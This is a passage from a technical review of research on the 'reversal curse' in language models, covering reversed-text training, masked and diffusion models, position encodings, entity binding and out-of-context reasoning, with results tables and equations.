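Ordinary text sometimes provides the backward link itself, when a phrase from the beginning recurs near the end. *RECALL* calls such a phrase a cycle token. In its simplest experiment, a two-layer transformer memorized sequences such as 79, 155, 264, 79. The model never saw 264 followed by 155, but it learned that 79 follows 264 and that 155 follows 79. When prompted with 264, it therefore wrote 79 and then 155. It did this for all 100 sequences. If several tokens had followed 79 in training, the model spread its guesses evenly over them.

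The title of a song or poem may play this role on the web. The phrase "Star-Spangled Banner" appears 73 times in the Wikipedia article on the American anthem, and each mention could lead back to the lyrics. When asked directly which line precedes "O say does that star-spangled banner yet wave", GPT-4 answered incorrectly. Nwadike's team instead prompted models to write out the lines around a given line, then pick the preceding one. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B succeeded on every famous text in the test. A commenter in the online discussion of Berglund's paper suggested a similar method, guessing that people recite poems backwards by recalling a chunk forwards and rearranging it.

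The experiment with numbers shows that cycles can work. The evidence that cycles explain the success with lyrics is weaker, because a model could get the surrounding lines by reciting the text from its opening. In both cases the model gets the answer from text it has already generated, and its weights still contain only forward steps.

### Facts in the prompt, facts in the weights

All these methods require someone to decide how to rearrange the text. Lampinen and colleagues instead let the model work out the consequences of its training data. They began by comparing Gemini 1.5 Flash fine-tuned on a dataset with the unmodified model given the same dataset in its prompt. The largest datasets were too long to use whole, so they sampled an eighth of the documents.

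On the celebrities, the prompt gave far better results. The team wanted to know whether this held for other inferences, and built three datasets with invented words:

- a hundred comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", where the test is whether glon are less or more dangerous than femp;
- 69 syllogisms, such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon", where the model should conclude that all troff are yomp;
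- the connected facts about animals and objects, spread over 2,200 short encyclopedia-like articles on 110 categories.

Putting the facts in the prompt gave better results on average than fine-tuning in all three, but the advantage was smaller than on the celebrities. Fine-tuning alone had some success on the syllogisms. The researchers suspect that simple association is enough for some of them, since a model that has seen "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" may find "All X include Z" likely without any logic. Neither method did well on categories when the training data gave only the larger group they belong to.

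The advantage of learning from the prompt depends on a capable model and fairly familiar material. When the team replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words, accuracy with the dataset in the prompt fell considerably. A smaller Gemini model sometimes did worse with the facts in its prompt than after fine-tuning.

### Training on the model's own inferences

The researchers next used in-context learning, the stronger method, to improve fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, they prompted a language model to write down what follows from the training data, and added its output to the training set. One prompt dealt with a single sentence at a time. Another gave the model the whole dataset and asked for everything that follows from one document when it is combined with the others.

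After fine-tuning on the enlarged set, Gemini reversed the celebrity facts about as well as it did with the dataset in its prompt. On the articles about categories, this fine-tuning often worked better than putting the dataset in the prompt. Accuracy improved even on reworded forward questions, which require no inference.

The added text worked better when the team split documents into single sentences and trained on each separately, which fits the factorization account. If a document states a fact in three wordings, the model can predict the second and third from the first, which is still in the context, so it learns little from them. Likewise, when every sentence of an invented biography begins with the person's name, the model can copy the name from earlier sentences and learns little from predicting it again.

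Adding inferences did not help with everything. The team also invented a mathematical procedure that, for example, turns "sin" into "meep", and fine-tuned Gemini on a few worked cases. Notes describing the type of expression improved the results if they came before the answer in training, but not after it. That suggests the benefit came from writing the note at test time, not from better learning. Notes written by a language model, using a prompt the team did not refine, gave no benefit.

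This method adds no new facts, since the reversals follow from the original sentences. The extra computation puts them in a form that fine-tuning can store. But the model does not discover by itself that it should reverse statements, because the single-sentence prompt includes worked examples, one of which turns "trillips are taller than zax" into "zax are shorter than trillips". The researchers tested only Gemini models, though they think it reasonable to extrapolate to other models, since others have documented both halves of the contrast in several models.

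### Whether reversed text sidesteps the question

In the online discussion of Berglund's paper, Gwern Branwen asked why anyone would not simply reverse the text during pretraining. He argued that a network need not predict only the next token, and that he would expect to be fluent in the alphabet both ways if he had sung it backwards as often as forwards in childhood. Nanda agreed that reversing the text should work, but said that this was "side-stepping the problem". Training on reversed text is like adding "B is A" for every "A is B", whereas people were interested in the finding that models do not infer "B is A" from "A is B".

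Gwern replied that this objection treats reversed training as cheating because it assumes that human brains learn without it, which nobody knows to be true. A brain that holds recent experience in something like a context could be predicting any part of it from any other, including earlier parts from later ones, with little extra computation. If so, a model trained in both directions would be more like a brain, and the reversal curse would show only that one-way prediction is an inferior way to train.

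The experiments on people do not settle this. Navarro and Wasserman's participants formed reverse associations that nobody had taught them, which looks like the inference that language models fail to make. But they would have behaved the same way if their brains had silently practised both directions during each trial.

If training in both directions teaches a language model that facts are reversible, the model should be able to reverse new facts that it learns in only one direction. Golovneva's team could test this directly with a model pretrained on a trillion tokens of reversed text. After ordinary fine-tuning on the celebrities, its accuracy on the reverse queries was 0.0% for name-first facts and 0.3% for description-first ones. Reversing the fine-tuning data fixed the failure on name-first facts, whether or not the model had seen reversed text in pretraining. As it stands, the result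 supports Nanda, since the model learned to read in both directions but not to reverse a fact learned in one. However, most of the reversed pretraining text had scrambled names, so a better version might do more.

The successes therefore show only that the same kind of network can hold a fact in both directions, and that the order of the training text decides whether it does. A model that stores two unrelated entries could produce the same results. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the internal representations of a fact and its reverse in models that answered both, and found no sign of a special link between the two representations.

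Lampinen's method is an intermediate case. The model is again fine-tuned on "B is A" as text, so it doesn't have to infer the reversal during fine-tuning. But the inference does happen earlier in the procedure, when a model derives the reversed sentence from the original in its context. This resembles the guess by Berglund's colleague that people make facts reversible by repeating them to themselves in both orders.

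### What it costs, and who uses it

Adding reversed copies doubles the number of training tokens or, if that number is fixed, halves the amount of distinct text. Finding names or phrases requires a second model to process the whole corpus, which Golovneva's team had the compute to do for only a twentieth of its reversed text. Writing out inferences takes even more compute, because a language model must generate them, sometimes with an entire dataset in its prompt for each document. That is feasible for a company's fine-tuning set but much less so for trillions of tokens from the web. Reversals added as ordinary sentences may also distort the statistics of the language, since people do not write both orders equally often.

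Reversed copies of training text also need to be marked as reversed. Kitouni and colleagues trained a model on chains in which A leads to B and B leads to C, together with unmarked copies that listed the items in reverse order. When asked what B leads to, or what leads to B, the model gave the wrong neighbour 44% of the time. It made no such errors when the reversed copies had a marker around them.

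The largest model that Golovneva's team pretrained on reversed text has 1.4 billion weights, about a three-hundredth as many as Llama 3.1 405B. No developer of a large model is publicly known to have adopted the method, though most disclose too little about their training for outsiders to rule it out.

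## Masked and diffusion language models

Masked training, like reordering the text, can supply predictions that left-to-right training leaves out. The model predicts hidden tokens from the text on both sides. Google trained its 2018 model BERT this way, with 15% of the tokens hidden. If the name is hidden in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", the model has to predict Barrington from her film, which next-token training on the same sentence never requires. Masked training let some of Kitouni's small models reverse facts, and other teams have tested it on larger ones.

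### Filling in blanks

GLM, a family of models from Tsinghua University, learns by filling in blanks. The model reads the text on both sides of a hidden run of tokens, then writes the missing tokens from left to right. GLM also supports ordinary next-token training, so the two methods can be compared on the same network. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, using facts about the invented celebrities that the training data stated with the name first.

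| Model | Fine-tuning method | Trained order (%) | Reverse (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM, 2 billion weights | next token | 69.3 | 0.0 |
| | filling blanks | 72.0 | 88.0 |
| GLM, 10 billion weights | next token | 72.0 | 0.0 |
| | filling blanks | 63.3 | 74.0 |
| Llama, 7 billion weights | next token | 67.3 | 0.0 |
| | BICO | 69.7 | 68.3 |
| Llama, 13 billion weights | next token | 58.7 | 0.0 |
| | BICO | 66.0 | 71.7 |

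*Exact-match accuracy in the experiments of Lv and colleagues.*

The GLM rows are the most informative because they differ only in training method, with the same network, sentences and settings. GLM filled in blanks throughout pretraining, but this did not help it reverse facts it later learned by next-token prediction. Golovneva's team found the same with a model pretrained on reversed text.

The team's method for giving Llama similar training is called BICO. Llama's tokens normally can't attend to later tokens, but during BICO fine-tuning they can. Llama encodes the distance between two tokens as a rotation, and it was not trained on the rotations for tokens that lie ahead. BICO therefore treats a token three places ahead as if it were three places behind. It replaces 15% of the tokens with padding that the other tokens ignore, and the model predicts the missing ones. Half of the updates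 still use ordinary next-token prediction, because the model otherwise loses some of its ability to write and to stop. At test time, Llama reads from left to right as usual.

BICO failed on description-first facts, where the reverse query gives a name and asks for the description. It made the right description more probable but hardly changed the number of correct answers. Blank filling in GLM also failed on these facts. Lv's team suspects that pretraining has taught models to expect many possible descriptions for one name. Outside the celebrity dataset, the gains were small. On mathematics problems rewritten to require working back from the answer, accuracy rose from 5.3% to 6.5%.

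### Diffusion models

BERT's fixed 15% suits it to filling small gaps, and it is a poor writer of whole passages. A masked diffusion language model trains with random-share masking, like Kitouni's more successful models. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, built one called LLaDA, with 8 billion weights, and trained it from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens. If the program hides each token of a text with probability $t$, the loss is

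$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t} \sum_{i\ \text{hidden}} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid \text{visible tokens})\right],$$

where dividing by $t$ stops texts with many hidden tokens from dominating the average.

To answer a prompt, LLaDA starts with a response in which every token is hidden. It predicts all of them at once, keeps the predictions with the highest probability, hides the rest again and repeats until none are hidden.

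Nie's team tested reversal on 496 pairs of neighbouring lines from famous Chinese poems, without training the model further. Given one line, the model had to produce the next line or the one before.

| Model | Next line (%) | Previous line (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | 34.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.9 | 38.0 |
| LLaDA 8B | 48.8 | 42.4 |

*Results from Nie and colleagues.*

LLaDA's two scores are close, as expected from masked training. But it beat Qwen at giving the previous line by only 4.4 points, or about 22 poems, and it was far worse than both other models at continuing a poem. The gap between LLaDA's scores is small partly because it learned the poems less well. The three models were also trained on different text, which may quote some of the lines out of order.

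Results are less favourable when diffusion models are trained on controlled facts. In *DiffER*, He, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained LLaDA further on 1,513 statements of the form "A's parent is B", and then on questions and answers in the same direction. The model answered "Who is A's parent?" correctly 92.0% of the time, "Who is B's child?" 46.7% of the time and "Whose parent is B?" 24.9% of the time. On a similar set about companies and their chief executives, it scored 83.7% in the trained direction and less than 1% in reverse. A second diffusion model, Dream, scored 78.1% on the parent questions in the trained direction and 21.3% in reverse.

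He et al. attribute the reversal failure to names that the model must reassemble from fragments, data that run in one direction, and too little training on how relations such as "parent" and "child" correspond. Their remedy addresses all three, but it raised the score only from 46.7% to 49.8%, so these causes may not be the main ones. The training procedure may be another cause. LLaDA trained on the statements for three passes, in which either name could be masked, and then on the questions for 50 passes, in which only the answer, B, was masked. Most of the training therefore required the model to predict B from A and never A from B, much like next-token training. He et al. did not test this possibility.

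### Masked fine-tuning of ordinary models

A model that reads only from left to right can also do a version of masked training, without any change to its attention. In *Diffusion-Inspired Masked Fine-Tuning for Knowledge Injection in Autoregressive LLMs*, Pan, Hahami and colleagues (2025) put a damaged copy of each passage in the prompt, with between 5% and 95% of its tokens replaced by a reserved symbol, and trained the model to write out the intact passage. If the damaged copy lacks Barrington's name but shows her film, the model must write the name after reading the film, so the training example contains the missing order in grammatical text.

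The team used the celebrity facts, 100 invented biographies and 94 Wikipedia articles about 2025 events, which the models could not have known about. They compared LLaDA with four ordinary models, including Llama 3.1 8B.

| Facts | Llama, next-token training with paraphrases | Llama, masked fine-tuning | LLaDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities, name first | 0.4 | 94.9 | 91.3 |
| Celebrities, description first | 7.1 | 92.3 | 79.0 |
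| Biographies | 0.1 | 59.8 | 69.6 |
| Wikipedia articles | 39.6 | 93.0 | 77.8 |

*Scores (%) on reverse questions in the experiments of Pan and colleagues. The last two columns are for training without paraphrases.*

The scores measure how many words of the right answer appear in the response, so they are more generous than exact matching. They also come from the best point in each training run. This may explain part of the contrast with BICO on description-first facts.

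Two controls show that the benefit comes from restoring the missing words. When the researchers replaced the damaged copy with random tokens, accuracy fell to the level of ordinary fine-tuning. When they left the copy undamaged, the model could reproduce the passage from it and learned nothing. The method roughly doubles the computation for each update, because every passage appears twice, but it needs no second model to write paraphrases.

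Pan's team also tried Golovneva's method of reversing text while keeping names intact. Llama then reversed only 12.5% of the name-first facts, compared with 89.7% in Golovneva's experiment. Pan's version used no paraphrases, which may explain the gap. Such differences in setup make scores from different fine-tuning studies hard to compare.

### Why hiding words is not enough

Jeon and colleagues noticed a gap in the idea that masked training succeeds because it covers every order of prediction. From the sentence "A is B", masked training can produce the example "? is B", where the question mark stands for a hidden token. This teaches the model to recover A when B is to its right. The reverse query is "B is ?", with B on the left, and training only on "A is B" sentences never shows that arrangement. A network could learn separate rules for B on the right and B on the left, so it could do perfectly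 in training and still fail the query.

Jeon's team explains why this does not happen, at least in a masked transformer with one layer. In this network, the score of a token for a gap is a sum of contributions from the visible tokens. If the gap is at position $i$ and B is at position $j$, then B adds

$$\alpha_{i,j}\, Y_{A,B}$$

to the score of A. The table entry $Y_{A,B}$ measures how strongly B favours A. The attention weight $\alpha_{i,j}$, between 0 and 1, determines how much of that evidence reaches the gap. Position affects only $\alpha$. The reason is that LLaDA, like most current models, uses rotary position embedding, or RoPE, which changes how strongly one token attends to another but leaves the content that attention carries unchanged. The queries "? is B" and "B is ?" therefore use the same table entry.

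Training on "? is B" raises this entry and lowers the entries for every rival of A. To show that the reverse query benefits, the researchers calculate the dot product of the two gradients, the quantity that was zero in the four-token table for left-to-right training. For the column of the table that belongs to B, it is

$$\alpha_{\text{fwd}}\,\alpha_{\text{rev}}\,\left(p_{\text{fwd}} - e_A\right)\cdot\left(p_{\text{rev}} - e_A\right) > 0.$$

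Here $p_{\text{fwd}}$ and $p_{\text{rev}}$ are the model's predicted probabilities for the two gaps, and $e_A$ is a vector with a 1 for A and 0 for everything else. In both brackets, subtracting $e_A$ makes the entry for A negative and leaves the others positive. Every product in the sum is therefore positive, so a small step on the forward example lowers the reverse loss.

In the four-token language from the earlier example, suppose that all scores start at zero and that B has an attention weight of 0.5 in both arrangements. After one update on "? is B" with a learning rate of 1, the entry for A in B's column is 0.375 and the other three are −0.125. Counting only this column, the probability of A in "B is ?" rises from 0.25 to 0.30, whereas left-to-right training on the same sentence left it at 0.25. If the attention weight in the reverse query were only 0.1, the probability would be 0.26,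 even though the table entries would be the same.

To answer the reverse query, the model must also give B enough attention. Jeon and colleagues prove that, under RoPE, the attention scores in the two arrangements are positively correlated on average when B is equally far from the gap in both. For the network sizes they consider and distances up to 50 tokens, the guaranteed correlation is at least 0.337. The proof assumes that the network's internal vectors vary in a particular way, which they describe as an idealization that nobody has established for practical models.

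### Changing how the model encodes position

The theory predicts that reversal should depend on how the network encodes position. Jeon's team trained one-layer masked models on the same letter pairs that its left-to-right model could not reverse, changing only the position encoding. The first version adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding, so B's contribution depends on its position and can't be stored in a single table entry. The second uses RoPE. The third uses ALiBi, which adds a distance-dependent number to the attention score and leaves the rest of the score the same in both arrangements.

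| Position encoding | Forward, 10 tokens | Reverse, 10 tokens | Forward, 20 tokens | Reverse, 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned position vectors | 98.3 | 11.5 | 97.8 | 27.8 |
| RoPE | 99.3 | 43.1 | 97.4 | 55.7 |
| ALiBi | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 99.5 |

*Accuracy (%) of the one-layer masked models of Jeon and colleagues, for two text lengths.*

All three versions learned the forward order from the same masked examples, but their reverse scores ranged from 11.5% to 99.8%. If masking alone explained reversal, the encoding should have mattered much less. This is the best evidence for the theory, though it comes from a tiny network and an artificial task.

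The researchers also fine-tuned LLaDA and Dream on parent-child facts in the forward direction only. In LLaDA, the attention scores for the two arrangements were positively correlated, and the two gradients pointed in broadly the same direction. The model's probability of giving the right answer to reverse queries rose during training but stayed below the forward probability. These measurements fit the theory, but a different mechanism that helped reversal would also tend to produce aligned gradients.

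The one-layer theory explains little about relations. Its model adds up separate contributions from each visible word, so B makes A more likely regardless of the rest of the sentence. A model that worked only this way would wrongly complete "glon are more dangerous than" with "femp" after learning that femp are more dangerous than glon. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that they do not explain how a model learns which relations are inverses, or when reusing evidence this way does harm.

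### Two entries for one fact

Coda-Forno and colleagues tested that error directly while studying what changes inside a model when it stops showing the reversal curse. They compared masked training with Pan's masked fine-tuning on four sets of invented facts, including Lampinen's connected set about animals and objects. They trained small models from scratch on the simple reversals, which are three-token facts about the team's miniature world. For the sets about celebrities and about nonsense entities, such as femp and glon, they used BERT-Large for masked training and Gemma 3 4B for masked fine-tuning. The training sets also stated many other facts in both orders so that the models could learn that the relations are reversible.

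| Facts | Masked training | Masked fine-tuning | Either method, source entity never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple reversals | 100 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Nonsense entities | 60.2 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Celebrities | 86.4 | 45.0 | 0 |

*Accuracy (%) on reverse queries in the experiments of Coda-Forno and colleagues. The table omits the connected set, for which the test in the last column is not well defined.*

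BERT and Gemma differ in size, architecture and pretraining, so the gap between the first two columns may not come from the training method. The more important result is in the last column, where the researchers still hid the relation and B but never A, and every model failed completely. Seeing A and B together, with attention running in both directions, did not teach the models to get from B to A.

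A model also fails in the forward direction when it reads a token during training but never has to predict it. In another version, the program hid A and the relation but never B. The model saw B in every example and used it to predict A, but scored 0% when asked to complete the forward fact with B.

The one-layer theory would allow a model to wrongly fill the gap after "glon are more dangerous than" with "femp", but the successful models never did. They had learned to produce A from B in the right kind of sentence, not just a loose association between the two words.

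To find out whether a fact and its reverse share a representation, Coda-Forno's team recorded activity in the feed-forward layers at the point where the model produces its answer. They compared the activity for 20 facts with the activity for their reverses and for other facts, using cosine distance, which measures the angle between two vectors. The reverse fact was far from the forward one, and in BERT it was about as far away as an unrelated fact.

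The representations of a fact and its reverse could be far apart and still be linked if the same offset always led from one to the other, as with the word embeddings of "king" and "queen". To test this, Coda-Forno and colleagues subtracted the vector for each reverse fact from the vector for the forward fact, then trained a linear classifier to distinguish these offsets from those between a fact and some other fact. For masked fine-tuning, the classifier could not distinguish reversals from offsets to unrelated facts. For masked training, it mainly confused reversals with offsets to other facts about the same source entity. They conclude that the models store the two directions as separate entries.

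A linear classifier can detect only a constant step or something close to it, so the models may connect the two directions by a more complicated rule, as the researchers acknowledge. Measuring at the answer position also favours their conclusion. The model is about to produce B for the forward query and A for the reverse query, so the two states would differ somewhat even if both drew on one stored fact.

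Separate entries are compatible with Jeon's shared storage. The table $Y$ has one entry for producing B from A, which training raises when B is hidden, and another for producing A from B, which it raises when A is hidden. Jeon's team proves that the word orders "? is B" and "B is ?" share the second entry, but their proof does not connect it to the first. If the program never hides A, the second entry gets no training, as the zeros in the last column suggest.

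Experiments that edit facts inside pretrained diffusion models also suggest that the two directions of a fact are stored separately. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, hid parts of a sentence from LLaDA and restored its internal states piece by piece to see which ones brought back the answer. The model looks up a fact at the position of whichever entity is visible, after mixing in the wording of the relation, so forward and reverse questions start the lookup from different entities. An editing method that wrote a new fact separately for each direction raised accuracy on reverse questions from 22.4% to 63.2% in LLaDA and from 20.3% to 83.6% in Dream. Published editing methods for left-to-right models gained less than three points.

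### Recall or understanding

GLM's reverse accuracy was 0% or 88% on the same sentences, depending only on which tokens it had to predict while learning them. This is hard to reconcile with the explanation that models fail to reverse facts because they do not understand that the relation holds in both directions, since GLM's understanding of identity would then have to depend on the choice of training loss.

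These successes are also weak evidence of understanding, because each method trained the model to predict A from B. A harder test is to show a model thousands of reversible facts, teach it a new one only by having it predict B from A, and then check whether it can predict A from B. Coda-Forno's small left-to-right model failed that test.

Masked training still leaves one step for the model to infer. Hiding "femp" teaches it to complete "? are more dangerous than glon", but the test requires it to complete "glon are less dangerous than ?". After training that stated 40% of the nonsense facts in both wordings, BERT did this correctly for 60.2% of the facts whose reverse it had never seen. It had learned how "more" and "less" correspond from the facts stated both ways, and applied this to the others. Ordinary next-token training may teach that correspondence just as well, but it gives the model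 no way to recall "femp" from "glon".

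## Learning reversal when each entity has a single representation

Coda-Forno's team found that models which answer both directions of a fact seem to store it as two separate entries. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2026) trace the curse to a more basic problem, which is that a transformer has no single representation of an entity for both directions to share. Someone who learns that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother presumably adds this to one idea of him and one idea of her. According to Nanda, a transformer recognises the name "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" with some of its weights and produces it with others.

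Cognitive scientists and neuroscientists have long studied a similar difficulty called the binding problem. When someone sees a red square next to a blue circle, some neurons respond to red, some to blue, some to squares and some to circles. The same neurons would respond to a blue square next to a red circle, so the brain must somehow bind red to the square and blue to the circle. Wang and Sun conjecture that the reversal curse is also a binding failure, in which the model does not bind into one concept its representations of an entity as input and as output.

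### Reversal without names

To test this, Wang and Sun first removed the names and represented each person and each relation as a single learnable vector. Each fact consisted of a first entity, a relation and a second entity, and the model had to predict the second entity from the other two. They trained the model on many facts in both directions and on others in only one direction, then tested it on the missing direction.

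They score the answers by mean reciprocal rank. The model ranks all candidates by probability, and the score is the average, over all questions, of 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer. First place counts as 1 and second place as 0.5. Standard transformers scored between 0.81 and 0.98 on the held-out reversals. Since any answer below first place counts for at most 0.5, the models ranked the right entity first for at least 62% of the questions at the low end of that range and at least 96% at the high end.

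The models predicted only from left to right, and their training data did not include the reverse of the facts in the test. Their success is evidence against the view, which Ma and colleagues find in much of the earlier research, that the reversal curse is an inherent limit of autoregressive models.

The experiment does not contradict Berglund's results, because it gives the model much more help. Berglund's team tested whether an already trained model would reverse a new fact without further instruction. Some of their celebrities did appear in both orders, but every description was unique, so a model could not learn how to reverse one relation and apply that to other pairs. Wang and Sun's model is trained on the same relations repeatedly, together with their inverses. It can learn from thousands of examples that "parent" and "child" are inverses, and then has to apply this to a pair that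 appeared in only one direction.

### Two vectors for one entity

But when Wang and Sun gave each entity a two-token name, accuracy on the reversed facts fell to 0.0%. The change of measure cannot explain the drop, because the model often ranked the correct entity first when entities had no names. Ma's team saw a milder effect in Llama, where the identity bridge worked less well as names grew longer.

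One of the two causes Wang and Sun propose for the reversal curse is that models represent entities inconsistently. When an entity is the subject of a fact, the model builds a vector for it from the tokens of its name, but when it is the answer, the model represents it through whatever makes those tokens probable as output. Next-token training does nothing to link the two representations.

A simple scoring rule shows why this matters. It is much simpler than a transformer, but it keeps the relevant parts. Let $a$ and $b$ be the vectors of two entities, and let a matrix $M_r$ stand for the relation $r$ between them. The forward fact gets the score

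$$a_{\text{in}}^\top M_r\, b_{\text{out}},$$

and the reverse fact, with the inverse relation $r'$, gets

$$b_{\text{in}}^\top M_{r'}\, a_{\text{out}}.$$

The subscripts mark the vector that the model uses when it reads an entity and the one it uses when it predicts the entity. As written, the two scores have no part in common, so an update that raises the first does nothing for the second. Now suppose that each entity has one vector for both roles, and that the model has learned from other facts that $M_{r'}$ is the transpose of $M_r$, the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged. Then

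$$b^\top M_{r'}\, a = b^\top M_r^\top a = a^\top M_r\, b,$$

and the two scores are the same number. If training on the forward fact moves $a$ and $b$ so that its score rises, the score of the reverse fact rises equally.

The examples in both directions teach the model how the two relations correspond, and the shared vectors let it reverse a new fact it has seen in only one direction.

### Overlapping names

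The other proposed cause is entanglement, in which learning about one entity disturbs the model's representation of others. It arises because the model computes each entity's vector from its name, using weights shared with other names.

Let $h_a$ be the vector that the model computes for entity $a$ with its weights $\theta$. A training step on a fact about $a$ tries to move this vector in the direction $-g_a$, where $g_a = \partial L / \partial h_a$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector. But the step can only change weights. For another entity $b$, the vector therefore changes by approximately

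$$\Delta h_b \approx -\eta \; \underbrace{\frac{\partial h_b}{\partial \theta}\left(\frac{\partial h_a}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top}}_{\text{overlap}} g_a .$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size, and $g_a$ is the correction needed to learn the fact about $a$. The overlap term compares how the two vectors depend on each weight. It is zero if $a$ and $b$ depend on entirely different weights, and large if they depend on the same weights in the same way.

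When every entity has its own learnable vector, the overlap between two different entities is zero, and the overlap of an entity with itself is the identity matrix. So the gradient step moves $h_a$ by $-\eta g_a$ and doesn't change any other entity's vector.

Now suppose the model represents a two-token name by adding the vectors of its tokens. A step on a fact about Tom Cruise moves the vectors for "Tom" and "Cruise" by $-\eta g_a$ each, so Tom Cruise's vector moves by $-2\eta g_a$. Tom Hanks's vector also contains "Tom", so it moves by $-\eta g_a$, half as far, even though Hanks has a different mother. If a hundred people in the training set are called Tom, each one's vector also moves when the model trains on facts about the other 99.

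Real transformers combine tokens in more complicated ways, which can reduce this interference or spread it further. Every name passes through the same layers, so even names with no token in common may overlap. In experiments, Wang and Sun varied how much names overlap and how deep the network is, and they report that the results support their account.

For reversal, the gradients of a fact and its own reverse should overlap, which is the kind of overlap Jeon's team found helpful in masked models. Entanglement is overlap between facts about different people, and it harms reversal. Giving each entity a single vector provides the helpful overlap without the harmful one. Computing that vector from a spelled-out name risks losing the first and introducing the second.

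### Predicting a concept instead of a token

Wang and Sun then redesigned the model so that it could reverse facts about entities with names. They based the design on the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA, an approach that the computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. A model of this type predicts a representation of the missing content instead of the content itself. For a fact about Cruise and his mother, it would

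1. turn the tokens of "Tom Cruise" into one vector;
2. combine this vector with the relation to predict a vector for the answer;
3. compare the prediction with the vector that the model computes from "Mary Lee Pfeiffer".

Her name is thus an input to the network even when it is the answer, so the model represents her the same way in both roles, which removes the inconsistency. Training must also give different entities different representations, because a model that gave every name the same vector would predict every answer's vector perfectly without learning any facts.

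Wang and Sun say this is the first design to break the reversal curse without "specialized data augmentation or non-causal masking", that is, without rewriting the training text or having the model predict missing words from the words on both sides. Reversal improved further when they added memory layers, which let the model keep the representations of different concepts apart. Such a layer generally looks up a few entries in a very large table, so two concepts mostly use and update different weights.

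Ma's team makes a similar claim for the identity bridge, although that method adds training items about every couple in the test. Wang and Sun add nothing about the tested facts. They change the model and what it predicts, and they rely on other facts that the training set states in both directions. Their method comes closer to the counterexample Berglund's team asked for, because the model never trains on a text in which the B of a tested fact leads to its A.

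The design relies on assumptions that ordinary text does not satisfy. Someone has to decide what the entities and relations are and where each name begins and ends. In a web page, the same person may appear as "Cruise", "the actor" and "he", and much of the text does not consist of facts about entities. A model that predicts a vector also needs a step to turn it into words. Wang and Sun describe learning such concepts "with less human scaffolding" as a broader open challenge.

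### Training only the new vectors

A pretrained model has already learned what words such as "equal" mean, so researchers can test whether it applies this knowledge to entities that were not in its training data. Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning*, added new tokens to the vocabulary of three models, gave each token a random vector and trained only those vectors. Anything the model learned about a new token therefore had to be stored in that token's single vector.

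Each training example was a question such as "Is $v_1$ equal to $v_2$?", and the models were trained to predict only the answer, "Yes" or "No". The equality examples formed two chains. In the first, $v_1$ equals $v_2$, $v_2$ equals $v_3$ and so on. The second linked another group of tokens in the same way, and one further example established that the two groups were not equal. The models then answered new questions that tested either symmetry (if $v_1$ equals $v_2$, then $v_2$ equals $v_1$) or transitivity (following the chain over two or more steps).

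| Model | Symmetry | Transitivity, 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

*Results for equality from Shaki and colleagues, averaged over ten runs. Guessing gives 0.5.*

Each score is the probability of the right answer divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". All three models did better than chance on symmetry, though even the best score was well below 1. They did somewhat better than chance on short chains and no better than chance on chains of four steps. With the facts in the prompt instead, Llama-3-8B scored 0.81 on symmetry, slightly more than the 0.75 it reached with trained vectors. On the celebrity facts, the gap was much larger, with nearly perfect scores when the facts were in the prompt and scores near zero when the model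 had to rely on training.

Shaki and colleagues conclude that the reversal curse is a linguistic phenomenon that comes from the ambiguity of the word "is", which a commenter on Language Log had also pointed out. They also object that Berglund's team tested whether a model *produces* A when given B, even though a model might judge "B is A" to be true without ever writing it.

Their objection about production is fair, and Lin's multiple-choice results support it. The explanation based on the word "is" is much weaker, because models also failed to reverse Kitouni's symbol pairs and Berglund's instructions, which don't rely on that word.

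The form of the training better explains the difference. Both new tokens appear in the question, before the answer, so a single update changes both vectors. The test also shows both tokens, and the model only has to judge the pair. It never has to find $v_1$ among all possible tokens when given $v_2$, which is the step that fails in the reversal curse.

The results for "smaller than" suggest that some of the success on equality may come from loose association. This relation cannot be reversed, so a model that has learned that $v_1$ is smaller than $v_2$ should deny that $v_2$ is smaller than $v_1$. After training only on true comparisons between neighbours, Llama-3-8B gave the right answer a score of 0.01. That score alone is weak evidence, because the model had learned from these examples to say "Yes". But with more varied training examples, it still scored only 0.12 for neighbouring tokens,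 rising to 0.97 for tokens nine places apart. It treated the relation between neighbours almost as if it were symmetric. People also compare distant numbers more quickly and accurately than close ones.

The trained vectors help to explain this pattern. Averaged over the ten runs, the vectors for an ordered set lay along a line, much like the model's own vectors for the numbers up to 100, and neighbours on a line are easy to confuse. For equality, the tokens of each chain formed a cluster. If training on "$v_1$ equals $v_2$" moves the two vectors closer together, the reverse needs no separate training, because distance is the same in both directions. The published version, *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), accordingly argues that the core of the reasoning happens during training, not when the model answers.

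### Where the fact goes

These successes seem to conflict with the proofs of Zhu and colleagues, in which training on a pair in one order never teaches the other order, however many other pairs the model has seen in both. The apparent conflict comes largely from what the proofs allow training to change.

Their bilinear model uses one vector per token for both roles, so it is consistent in Wang and Sun's sense, yet it shows the reversal curse. This happens because the vectors are fixed, so training can store a fact only in the matrix $\Theta$ in the score $x^\top \Theta\, y$. The part of an update that favours $y$ after $x$ adds a multiple of $x y^\top$ to this matrix. For vectors of length 1, this raises the reverse score $(x \cdot y)^2$ times as much as the forward score. If the two vectors are nearly perpendicular, with a dot product of 0.05, the reverse score gains only 1/400 as much.

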